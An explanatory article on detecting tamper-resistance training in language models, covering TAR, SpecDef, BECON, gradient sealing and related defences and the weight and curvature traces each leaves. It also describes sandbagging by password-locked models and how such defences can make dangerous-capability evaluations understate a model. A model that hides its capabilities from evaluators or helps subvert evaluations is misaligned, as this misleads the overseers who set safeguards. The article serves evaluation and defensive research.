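# Detecting tamper-resistance training from weight statistics and loss-landscape geometry

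## Why would an inspector need to know whether a model was trained to resist fine-tuning?

Tamper-resistance training is any training or direct editing of a neural network that makes later training towards a chosen capability slow or unsuccessful. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and dangerous capabilities such as expert knowledge of pathogens. Developers who publish a model can use it to keep such knowledge from the people who download the model. The same resistance hinders people who test models for danger, because one of their better tests is to train the model on the dangerous skill and see how good it becomes.

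Suppose a company submits a model to an outside inspector, who wants to know the most the model could do to help someone build a biological weapon. The inspector gives it a multiple-choice exam in hazardous biology, and it scores 28%, where guessing would score 25%. The inspector then tries several ways of training it on biology, and the best of them raises the score to 36%. These scores could mean that the model knows little biology and learns it slowly. They could also mean that the model has the knowledge, but its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, resist the training that would bring that knowledge out.

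Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured these scores in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using a version of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called TAR. Without TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70%.

Developers use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to decide when stricter safety plans take effect, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A score that is too low can therefore lead to a dangerous model being deployed with too few safeguards. One possible cause the paper lists is bad actors deliberately training a model to subvert the evaluation.

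### Why inspectors fine-tune

Asking a model questions gives an inspector only a lower bound on its dangerous capabilities. A dangerous answer shows that the model can give it, but if none appears, an untried prompt might still draw one out. Nobody can try every prompt, because, as Che and colleagues note, there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe.

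Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It usually helps a model perform a skill more than a prompt can, so if fine-tuning fails to produce the skill, users with prompts will probably fail too. Che and colleagues compare this to engineers testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through unlearning, which is training that suppresses or removes a capability the model already had. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. It also matched or beat separate attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, on 60 of them. Fine-tuning therefore gave an upper bound on what the attacks could achieve in most cases but not all, and the result comes from one family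 of models. The evidence supports little more than the team's own term, "conservative estimate".

Fine-tuning also takes little data or compute. No run in that study used more than 16 updates or 128 examples, yet one unlearned model went from 24% back to 71%, matching the original. Taylor and colleagues found something similar with sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability on a test. They built models that did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a single correct answer to an exam question restored full performance in all of them. However, some of the honest models also improved, and the team cautions that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

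So inspectors have good reason to rely on fine-tuning. But when fine-tuning has little effect, they can conclude that the capability is absent only if they assume that training changes this model's weights about as readily as it changes those of other models. Tamper-resistance training is designed to make that assumption false.

### Weights, gradients and curvature

A neural network consists of numbers called weights and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights. The *loss* measures how wrong the outputs are on some set of data. For example, if a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is ½(*w* − 1)², then the loss is 0.5 at *w* = 0 and zero at the ideal weight, *w* = 1.

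The *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Here it is −1 at *w* = 0, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Ordinary training moves the weights opposite to the gradient, and the *learning rate* controls the size of the move. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) explains both terms concisely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.405. With a learning rate of 1, the weight reaches the ideal value in a single step. Fine-tuning repeats such steps, starting from the weights of a model that is already capable.

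The largest safe training step depends on how quickly the slope of the loss changes. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this. Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0, and a loss of 50(*u* − 1)² + ½(*v* − 1)². Its Hessian has the entries 100 for *u* and 1 for *v*, with zeros elsewhere, so the loss surface is a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes *u* overshoot by more at every step, so the rate has to stay below that. At 0.01, *u* reaches 1 on the first step, while *v* closes only 1% of its remaining gap per step and needs 69 steps to get halfway. If the dangerous skill depends on *v*, an inspector who stops after 16 steps has seen about 15% of the movement that longer training would bring.

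Most weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along its principal directions. A matrix that triples its input along one of these directions and halves it along the other has singular values of 3 and 0.5. The *condition number* is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 6. The Hessian in the example has singular values of 100 and 1, so its condition number is 100.

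*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) links weight matrices to curvature by proving a lower bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian. One factor in that bound is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The bound also depends on how well the directions of neighbouring matrices line up, so it can be weak. But if the weight matrix's largest singular value is increased enough while the other factors are held steady, training has to take tiny steps. This gives some reason to look for resistance in the weights themselves.

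### How a capable model gets a low score

An inspector's verdict can depend on the learning rate alone. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology at five learning rates. The TAR version scored 29.0% before fine-tuning and only 30.7% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, one millionth. At five times that rate, it reached 60.9% in about 126 steps. An inspector who tried only the lowest rate would have reported that the model did barely better than guessing. That rate is slow for most models, which partly explains this result, but another unlearned model in the same comparison reached 60.7% at that rate in 120 steps.

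One remedy is to try many settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng et al., 2026) did this with nine attacks on 21 open models, running 40 trials for each pairing, and at least one attack succeeded on every model. It measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, and restoring compliance is easier than teaching a model knowledge it lacks. Still, one could take the result to mean that an inspector who tries enough settings needs no test for tamper resistance.

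That seems too quick, mainly because a research team attacking a known model can tell when it has finished. Che and colleagues knew that the undefended model scored 70%, so they could see that 36% was a partial recovery. The inspector of an unfamiliar model has no such figure and cannot tell whether the next 40 trials would be worth running. Those trials may also take a lot of computation. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during the original training of a model with one billion weights. Fine-tuning that model to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much text as fine-tuning a model whose training data had simply excluded medical material.

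A model trained on filtered data can be hard to tell from one altered to resist fine-tuning, because a model that really lacks a capability also tends to learn it slowly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two published models of 6.9 billion weights for 293 updates, one originally trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without the hazardous biology. On questions held back from the fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered one 45.3%. The team then rewrote the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs and repeated the fine-tuning, after which it scored 42.7%.

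The final scores of 42.7% and 45.3% are practically the same, given three runs per model and a spread of four to five points. An inspector therefore couldn't tell from the scores which model had trained on the material and which had not.

### Where the defences come from

Researchers developed these methods openly, to protect published weights from misuse. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, started from the observation that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. A forum post of the same name summarises the paper and gives the example of a company that releases a strong model with safeguards, which an attacker fine-tunes on a few phishing messages to produce an agent that builds fraudulent websites and collects credit card numbers. The post's proposed measure of a defence is the number of training steps an attacker needs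 to reach a set threshold of harm. A good defence should also preserve harmless abilities and work against harmful data that the defender never saw. Ideally, the model stays trainable for other purposes.

TAR belongs to this line of work. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented it as a tool for developers and regulators and put the code and models online. In their own tests, the defence lowered the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Hossain and colleagues explain that developers build such defences because they cannot control fine-tuning once people can download the weights, and only a defence already built into the weights still applies. Their benchmark used defended models that the original teams had released publicly.

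Newer proposals have the same purpose but a wider scope. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* targets attackers who run thousands of updates. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) is meant to stop a model from acquiring a designated capability from new data, whereas most earlier work protected existing safeguards. This second aim is more troublesome for an inspector, because it would also keep the score low for a model that never had the capability but could otherwise have learned it quickly.

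A trace is any measurable property that differs between models with and without tamper-resistance training. Finding one is evidence that somebody used such a method, but not evidence of their motive. An owner who plans to publish the weights has a legitimate reason to apply TAR, and may submit exactly the same file for inspection as an owner who wants to hide something. If an inspector finds a trace, a low score after fine-tuning is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

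### What the inspector may hold

The traces an inspector can look for depend on what the owner provides and what the inspector can get elsewhere. The parent model in the last row is the version before tamper-resistance training or unlearning.

| Material | What it lets the inspector measure |
|---|---|
| The submitted weights alone | Singular values and condition numbers of the weight matrices; performance on harmless tasks; gradients and curvature on ordinary text |
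| The weights and data on the target capability | Loss, gradients and curvature on that data; the course of fine-tuning at different learning rates, including where it stalls |
| The weights, the data and the parent model | The size and pattern of the change in the weights; the loss at points between the two models; the same fine-tuning run on both |

An inspector who has only the weights needs control models to compare them with, meaning comparable models known to have had no tamper-resistance training. There are plenty of candidates for a common architecture, but there may be none for a new one outside the owner's servers.

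If the inspector instead fine-tunes on data about the target capability (the one the defence is meant to stop a model from recovering or acquiring), they can't count on finding material the defence doesn't cover. Defenders try to prevent such gaps, as the immunization criteria show. The data may also be only a stand-in for the target capability. WMDP, the exam used in the studies above, tests expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind but not the hazardous knowledge itself, as Tamirisa and colleagues explain.

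A genuine parent model helps an inspector most. The testers in the study by Taylor and colleagues had a weaker reference model that they knew to be benign, but an inspector may not have one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that restores hidden performance by matching part of a suspect model's internal activity to that of an honest one, but lists finding an honest reference outside the laboratory as an open problem. If the owner started from a public model, the inspector can download it. Otherwise the parent comes from the owner, who could supply one that is also defended. Some defended models have no useful parent. Glarou and Jaggi suppress the knowledge while the model is first being trained, so there is no finished, undefended version.

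## What should each kind of tamper-resistance training do to the loss surface?

Fine-tuning starts from the submitted weights and changes them in directions that lower the loss on a set of texts. An owner can make this fail by keeping the loss high and level along the paths an attacker is likely to take, by making the loss so steep in some directions that only tiny steps are safe, by flattening the loss around the submitted weights, or by ensuring that progress on dangerous material damages the model's other abilities. Researchers have tried all four. In each case the training objective gives a good idea of what an inspector might find, although training may have achieved that objective only partly or in an unexpected way.

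A tamper-resistant model is hardest to distinguish from a model trained on filtered data, or *data-filtered model*, because both can learn slowly. But nobody deliberately shaped the data-filtered model's loss surface. On the missing material, its loss should be about as high as its lack of knowledge explains, and its gradient should be large enough to learn from. A trace of tamper-resistance training is most useful where it differs from this pattern.

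### Rehearsing the attacks

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with self-destructing models. Meta-learning usually searches for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but they used it to find starting weights for BERT-family language models that make a harmful task hard to learn. Tamirisa and colleagues built on the idea with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which they applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

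Their procedure begins by suppressing the hazardous knowledge in a way that does not need to be robust. They assign every token a fixed random vector, then train the model so that its internal activity on hazardous biology points along those vectors. After that comes the tamper-resistance training itself, which repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
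2. At regular points along the way, measure a *tamper-resistance loss* on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. At each of those points, work out which change in the weights would lower that loss, and average the results.
4. Go back to the original weights and apply the averaged change there, together with a change that preserves performance on harmless text.

If θ stands for all the weights, the whole objective is to minimise

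*λ*₁ × (average tamper-resistance loss at attack(θ)) + *λ*₂ × (retain loss at θ)

where attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. For biosecurity, the team set *λ*₁ to 4 and *λ*₂ to 1. The retain loss adds the ordinary loss on harmless text to a penalty for any change in the model's internal activity on that text. Step 4 contains a shortcut, because it applies to the original weights a gradient that belongs to the attacked ones. An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects all 64 steps, which is too expensive for a model of this size.

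The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. Henderson's team, as Tamirisa and colleagues describe it, reversed the sign of the attacker's loss so that training maximised it. On Llama, the attacker's loss then rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but was low again later, so an attacker only had to keep training. Tamirisa's team instead maximised entropy, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. With that change, the defence eventually held at every step of the simulated attack.

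An inspector should therefore expect a loss on hazardous text that is very high and stays high. When the team fine-tuned a TAR model for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, its loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. The same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss of a model defended with LLMU, an unlearning method, down to the level at which the knowledge returns.

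A loss of 7 is extreme. The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so 7 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 1,100 tokens. A data-filtered model would not have a loss that high, because it can still predict many of the ordinary English words in a biology paper. The inspector might notice the difference before fine-tuning, since the TAR model's entropy was close to its maximum from the start of the attack until about step 200.

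The plateau should be most reliable against attacks like those simulated in training, and the team's own experiments support this. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 made the plateau higher and longer. With 64 steps, it was consistent for about 500 steps of real fine-tuning, but by 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the training data. The kind of attack matters too. Attacks that trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous biology brought the score back to 58.7% when TAR's simulated attacks did not include that sequence. After the team added it, the same attacks reached only 29.7%.

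Rosati and colleagues overcame TAR much faster in their comparison of learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00003, between the two used in the biosecurity rehearsals, their TAR model reached 61.8% in about 66 steps. They used a slightly later version of Llama and a different fine-tuning setup, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other. But an inspector can't count on seeing a long plateau even if the owner used TAR.

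The result was stranger when Tamirisa and colleagues left out the random-vector stage. The model scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before the attacks and an average of 35.5% after them, even though the attacks trained it on biology. Ignorance is a very hard way to explain that drop. A score that falls during fine-tuning on relevant material deserves an explanation wherever it appears, although an owner hiding a capability would probably not submit this version, because a score of 47.3% is already evidence of considerable knowledge.

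Some defences of this type should not produce a flat loss. When TAR trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests, it uses a loss that compares the probability of a refusal with that of a harmful answer. Training requires only that the refusal remain the more likely of the two after an attack, so the harmful answer can still become more likely than it was before the attack.

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) uses a similar preference loss but replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network. This network takes the defended model's internal activity on a harmful prompt as input and produces a patch for that model's weights in a single pass. The patch is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 patch needs 65,536 numbers, while changing every entry would take almost 17 million.

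The two networks train alternately. First the attacking network trains to produce patches that make the harmful answer more likely than the safe one. Then the defended model trains to make the safe answer more likely with the patch applied. A separate loss, calculated without a patch, preserves general ability. If this works, the model should keep refusing after a wide range of low-rank changes to its weights. The objective gives much less reason to expect this after a long fine-tuning run, which can move the weights well outside the region the patches covered.

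Sanyal and colleagues also build the defence itself from low-rank changes. An inspector with the parent model could subtract its weights from the submitted model's and should find a low-rank difference in each altered matrix. Many developers use LoRA for harmless fine-tuning, though, so this would be weak evidence that the owner trained the model to resist tampering.

### Raising the curvature

Two models can compute the same function and respond very differently to training. The smallest example has two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both, so that *f*(*x*) = *abx*. With a single training example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(*ab* − 1)², which is zero whenever *ab* = 1. At any such pair of weights, the second derivative of the loss is *b*² with respect to *a* and *a*² with respect to *b*, and the mixed second derivative is 1, so the singular values of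 the Hessian are *a*² + *b*² and 0.

With *a* = *b* = 1, the top curvature is 2, and training is stable at learning rates below 1. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01, the model computes the same function, but the top curvature is about 10,000 and the learning-rate limit drops to 0.0002. The loss curves sharply along *b* because *a* multiplies any change in *b* by 100.

Suppose somebody fine-tunes both versions to double their input, so that the target becomes 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the balanced version's output moves from 1 to about 1.02, while the stretched version's overshoots to 101. At a rate of 0.0001, the stretched version moves *b* from 0.01 to 0.02 and reaches the target in a single step. High curvature therefore made the usual learning rate fail without making the task slow to learn.

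Rosati and colleagues build their defence on this kind of change, and they motivate it with two standard bounds on the number of training steps. Let *L* be the largest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move, which is at least as large as the top singular value of the Hessian. Let *d* be the distance from the starting weights to a suitable end point. Plain gradient descent is sure to find a point where the gradient is no larger than *ε* after

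(*Ld*)² / *ε*² steps.

For a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, a faster method due to Nesterov is sure to bring the loss within *ε* of its minimum after

√(2*Ld*² / *ε*) − 1 steps.

Making *L* a hundred times larger multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about 10. Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough for an attacker, because the paper derives them from an upper limit on the remaining error. They do not prove that fewer steps would fail, although the paper presents them as the number an attacker needs. In the two-weight example, a single step succeeded.

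The paper's lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value, which the first section described in words, comes from the way layers combine. In a network of several layers, parts of the Hessian have the form *ABC*, where *B* is a weight matrix and *A* and *C* depend on the data and the rest of the network. The bound is

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(*A*) × σ₁(*B*) × σ(*C*) × cos *θ*₁ × cos *θ*₂

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, and σ(*A*) and σ(*C*) are suitably chosen singular values of *A* and *C*. The cosines lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely neighbouring matrices are aligned. In a three-layer network, for instance, *B* is the middle layer's weight matrix in the part of the Hessian that links the first layer to the third.

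Their method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), raises this bound by stretching weight matrices without any training. It breaks a chosen matrix into its principal directions, multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, and inserts an extra layer that divides by α along the same directions. With α = 1,000, a matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5 would become one with 3,000 and 0.5. Its condition number would rise from 6 to 6,000, and the extra layer would have singular values of 1 and 0.001. The procedure takes less than 15 seconds on ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights.

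In a real network, an attacker can't escape as easily as in the two-weight example, because SpecDef stretches only a few directions. A learning rate small enough for those directions barely moves the rest of the weights, and very small updates are lost to rounding. Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with an α of about one divided by the smallest learning rate that still works, or a million for many language models, but a smaller α was enough in practice. They stretched the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with α = 10,000, then fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology at five learning rates. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) more than doubled in every run, by about step 13 on average.

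So an inspector should expect a SpecDef model to collapse during fine-tuning, which looks quite different from slow learning. This should happen on any data, since the method doesn't distinguish between topics. A few steps of fine-tuning on cookery would reveal the collapse as well as fine-tuning on biology would, whereas a data-filtered model should learn cookery without difficulty.

With adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size during training, a modest α can instead speed up learning because it makes the gradients larger. The team also tried the Muon optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001. The model without stretching reached only 29% after 765 steps, while with α = 1,000 it averaged 53% after about 335, although individual runs varied a lot. An inspector might therefore find suspiciously large singular values in a model that still learns well.

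The inserted layers are also visible. Each is a matrix multiplication next to another with no nonlinear function between them, and few designers would have a reason to build a network that way. Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide this, and they point out that an attacker could multiply the two matrices back together. An owner could avoid the extra layer by folding the correction into an existing one, but only if the functions between the layers scale in proportion to their input, and standard language models mostly lack such functions.

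### Slowing one kind of data

An owner who wants a useful model needs a defence that applies to the target capability and leaves other fine-tuning alone. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when this is possible for a simple type of model. A fixed part, the feature extractor, transforms the input, and the attacker trains only a linear layer on top of it. The extractor in their theory is itself a single matrix, which also makes the Hessian easy to write down:

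Hessian = *E*ᵀ*KE*

where *E* is the extractor and *K* describes how strongly the data vary in each direction and how those variations go together.

They call a model immunised if its extractor greatly raises the condition number on harmful data without raising it on the original training data, and the model still performs well on its original task. They focus on the condition number, κ, because of another standard bound. With a suitable fixed learning rate on a bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the ideal weights after *t* steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. Halving that limit takes about 69 steps when κ is 100, and about 6,931 when κ is 10,000.

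One extractor can treat two datasets differently even with only two input features. For example, it might leave the first feature unchanged and shrink the second a hundredfold. If the harmful data vary equally in both features, the Hessian has singular values of 1 and 0.0001, so κ is 10,000. If the harmless data have a standard deviation a hundred times larger in the second feature than in the first, the extractor cancels that imbalance and κ is 1, the value at which training is easiest.

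The method depends on a difference between the datasets, because Zheng and colleagues note that no extractor can make one dataset hard and the other easy if the principal directions of the harmful and harmless data align perfectly, in the same order of importance. An inspector could therefore compare how hard it is to train the model on different harmless topics. If an owner has made a model resist training on dangerous virology, ordinary virology is probably similar enough to become harder too, and it should be harder than, say, tax law. However, a data-filtered model could show a similar pattern, because filters also remove harmless text that resembles the dangerous kind.

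This selective version should be harder to see in the weights alone than SpecDef. In the two-feature example, the extractor has singular values of 1 and 0.01, which might be perfectly normal for its architecture. Its effect appears only when the inspector measures curvature on the target data and on something else. The top curvature may look normal as well, because an owner can raise a condition number by shrinking the smallest singular value and leaving the largest where it was. The training loss that Zheng and colleagues propose allows either. It is

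1 / (½ × mean of the squared singular values − ½ × square of the smallest)

and it approaches zero as the condition number grows without limit.

The theory covers only linear models. The team reports that the method also works on two kinds of image classifier, ResNet and ViT, but the Hessian's condition number is hard to use for a large language model. If the model has eight billion weights, its Hessian has eight billion rows and columns. The Hessian's smallest singular value may also be zero or close to it, as in the *abx* model, where *a* and *b* can change together without affecting the output. In that model the condition number is infinite for both the balanced and the stretched weights, even though their top curvatures differ by a factor of 5,000.

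### Flattening the ground

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training. The valley from the first section, with a loss of 50(*u* − 1)² + ½(*v* − 1)², has the same condition number wherever training starts. From *u* = *v* = 0, the slow weight *v* needed 69 steps to get halfway, but if *v* starts at 1, only the fast weight *u* has to move, and training finishes in one step. The bound on distance still holds, since it only rules out training slower than the limit.

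To rule out fast training one needs a bound in the other direction, and the paper supplies it. For a bowl-shaped loss, a condition number above 2 and most workable learning rates, the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss after *t* + 1 steps is at least

(1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ × (initial gap) − (a sum over the steps taken)

in which each step contributes its squared gradient length, multiplied by a factor that depends on the learning rate and κ. When κ is very large, this comes down to something simple. The remaining gap is at least the initial gap minus the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradient lengths. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of length 10 allows the loss to fall by as much as 1 in a single step. A gradient of length 0.1 allows a fall of at most 0.0001.

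The bound therefore guarantees slow training only if the gradients also stay small. A *plateau* is a region where the loss on the target data is high but its gradient is close to zero. A downhill route out may exist, but the attacker makes little progress at first. A plateau should be easier to create than a trap, which has no downhill route out. Rosati and colleagues doubt that defenders could use such traps, because they are rare in large networks and very hard to find.

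The proof assumes positive curvature in every direction, which large networks don't have. It also describes plain gradient descent, while most people fine-tune language models with AdamW. AdamW rescales each gradient by its recent size, so its steps stay about as long as usual even where the slope is slight. How long a plateau delays fine-tuning with AdamW will therefore depend on its width as well as its flatness.

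Nguyen and colleagues turn the two requirements into a training method, BECON. To make a plateau, they move the weights a short, fixed distance in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalise the model by the amount the loss falls. For a short distance, that fall equals the distance times the length of the gradient, so the penalty pushes the gradient towards zero. Examples whose loss changes most under the move count for more.

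Because they can't compute the Hessian, they replace its condition number with a substitute that takes little compute. They divide a batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and calculate a gradient for each. The largest singular value of an approximate Hessian is at least a constant times the largest squared gradient length, and its smallest non-zero singular value is at most the same constant times the smallest squared length. Training lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest, which raises the lower bound on the approximate condition number. If four groups have gradients of length 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that bound is 10,000.

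An approximation made from a few gradients covers only a few directions out of billions, so a high value is weak evidence about the condition number of the whole model. It could still be a good sign of tamper-resistance training. An inspector can repeat the calculation on the submitted model and should find mostly small gradients on the target data, with a few groups that have very large ones. The plateau penalty works against those large gradients, and it is hard to predict from the objective alone which effect will be stronger in a trained model.

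A small gradient is suspicious only when the loss is high, because only a model on a plateau has both. A model that has already learned the material also has a small gradient, but its loss is low and there is little left to improve. A data-filtered model should have a high loss and a large gradient.

*Gradient sealing* produces small gradients by closing gates. Many layers contain these units, which pass on a signal when their input is positive and almost nothing when it is strongly negative. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient for the weights that feed a gate by the slope of the gate function. For SiLU, the gate function in Llama models, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 and about −0.002 at an input of −8. If hazardous text drives a gate's input that low, the weights that feed the gate get almost no gradient from that text. The gate's output is close to zero, so the weights that receive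 it also get little gradient.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* describes how to choose the gates. The defender fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and notes which gate inputs rise. The defender then returns to the original weights and trains the model to push those inputs far below zero on forbidden text, suppress forbidden answers, and behave normally otherwise.

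The paper's theory covers a single small step of fine-tuning. If only certain directions in weight space affect the forbidden capability, the step can raise that capability by at most a constant times the learning rate times the size of the part of the gradient in those directions, plus a much smaller correction. That part can be large even when the score at release is low. The team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a benchmark of facts about invented authors, then applied existing unlearning methods to stop it from learning about authors it had not seen. Fine-tuning then raised the score for reproducing the forbidden facts from 0.032 to 0.257 with a method called RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another called NPO.

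They also found that the channels that changed most in the disposable copy tended to change most when the model later learned different facts about the same authors, with a rank correlation of 0.617. Blocking all updates through the top 10% of those channels in each layer cut the amount learned by 24.35%, so about three quarters of the learning still happened through other channels. An inspector should therefore not expect the whole gradient to vanish in a sealed model. A clearer sign would be a set of gates that shut firmly on the target text but work normally on other text, which the inspector can check by running the model without training it. Ordinary models also use different gates for different topics, so the inspector would need control models to judge how many shut gates are too many.

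*Representation noising*, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise. We can guess how this affects gradients from how they are computed. The gradient for a weight matrix is the error at its output multiplied by the activity at its input. If the activity on different examples points in unrelated directions, their gradients should partly cancel when training averages them. For example, the average of a hundred unrelated gradients of length 1 has length about 0.1. An inspector might therefore find long gradients on single examples of harmful text but an unusually short average gradient over the whole batch.

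This may not slow fine-tuning much, because the same text always produces the same "noise", which later layers can learn to decode. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their random-vector stage alone brought the biosecurity score down to 27.3%, but the score recovered to an average of 61.6% after their attacks. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a model with representation noising went from 32.5% to 62.9% in about 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005. At the lowest rate, 0.000001, it reached only 46.8% after 510 steps. A model with traces of random-looking activity could therefore still be quite easy to fine-tune.

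### Tying harmful learning to general damage

Wang, Zhu and Wang proposed a "self-destructive language model" in 2025. An attacker can still train it on harmful data, but this training is supposed to ruin the model's general ability and make it useless.

A short calculation shows what this requires of the gradients. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and *h* the gradient on harmless data. One small step against *g* changes the harmless loss by

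−(learning rate) × (*g* · *h*)

where *g* · *h* is the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. The harmless loss rises only if the dot product is negative. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 then lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 and raises the harmless loss by 0.008. A defender could therefore couple the two kinds of learning by adding a penalty that pushes this cosine towards −1.

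Unlike most of the other traces, this one involves a relationship between two datasets, so the gradient on each could look normal when measured separately. If a model has simply never seen the material in one dataset, there is no obvious reason for the two gradients to oppose each other strongly. That material mostly uses the same language as other text, so learning it should often help a little with other text, or at least do no great harm.

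An attacker could get around a partial coupling by training on harmful and harmless text at once, so that each step follows the sum of the two gradients. With a cosine of −0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, each loss then falls by 0.002 per step. The harmful loss falls a fifth as fast as it did with harmful text alone, but the model doesn't collapse. The two gradients cancel completely only if they have equal length and a cosine of exactly −1. An inspector who sees a model collapse during fine-tuning could therefore mix in harmless text and try again.

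Collapse alone would not identify this mechanism, because SpecDef causes it on any data and TAR can cause it too. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that ordinary users of a TAR model must keep hazardous text out of their training data or risk poor performance. Fine-tuning a normal model too aggressively on a narrow topic also makes it forget other things. Fine-tuning on harmless data helps distinguish these cases. After training on economics, a TAR model improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. SpecDef with a large enough α should prevent that improvement in economics, while a model with coupled gradients should allow it.

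An owner can combine several of these methods, and BECON combines two, so a real model might show more than one of the patterns below.

| Mechanism | Expected trace | Material needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed fine-tuning attacks (TAR) | Very high loss on target text that stays flat during fine-tuning, at least on routes similar to the rehearsed ones | Weights and target data |
| Rehearsed weight patches (AntiDote) | Refusals that survive many low-rank changes to the weights; a low-rank difference from the parent | Weights and harmful prompts; the parent model for the difference |
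| Stretched singular values (SpecDef) | A few enormous singular values; extra linear layers that cancel them; collapse when fine-tuned on any topic | Weights alone for the first two; any training text for the third |
| Selective condition number (Zheng and colleagues) | Much more uneven curvature on target data than on other data | Weights, target data and harmless data |
| Plateau with uneven curvature (BECON) | High loss with a small gradient on target data; a few groups of examples with very long gradients | Weights and target data |
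| Gradient sealing | Many gates firmly shut on target text and working normally on other text | Weights, target data, harmless data and control models |
| Representation noising | Random-looking internal activity on target text; gradients that cancel across examples | Weights and target data |
| Coupled gradients | Gradients on target data and harmless data that point in opposing directions | Weights, target data and harmless data |

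## Do the weights of a defended model look unusual on their own?

SpecDef is the only method in the table above that should leave a trace in the submitted weights alone. The other methods mostly train a model to behave in a certain way on target text or after an attack, and many different sets of weights could produce that behaviour. Their training may still have left an unintended mark. An inspector could test for such a mark without hazardous data or a parent model. Calculating singular values for the test would also be quick, since SpecDef does the same and edits ten layers in seconds.

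### Norms and singular values

The simplest statistic is a matrix's *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so a matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5 has a norm of about 3.04. Increasing the 3 to 3,000 raises the norm to about 3,000, but shrinking the 0.5 to 0.0005 only lowers it to 3.00. The norm is therefore useful for detecting a large stretch, but not much else.

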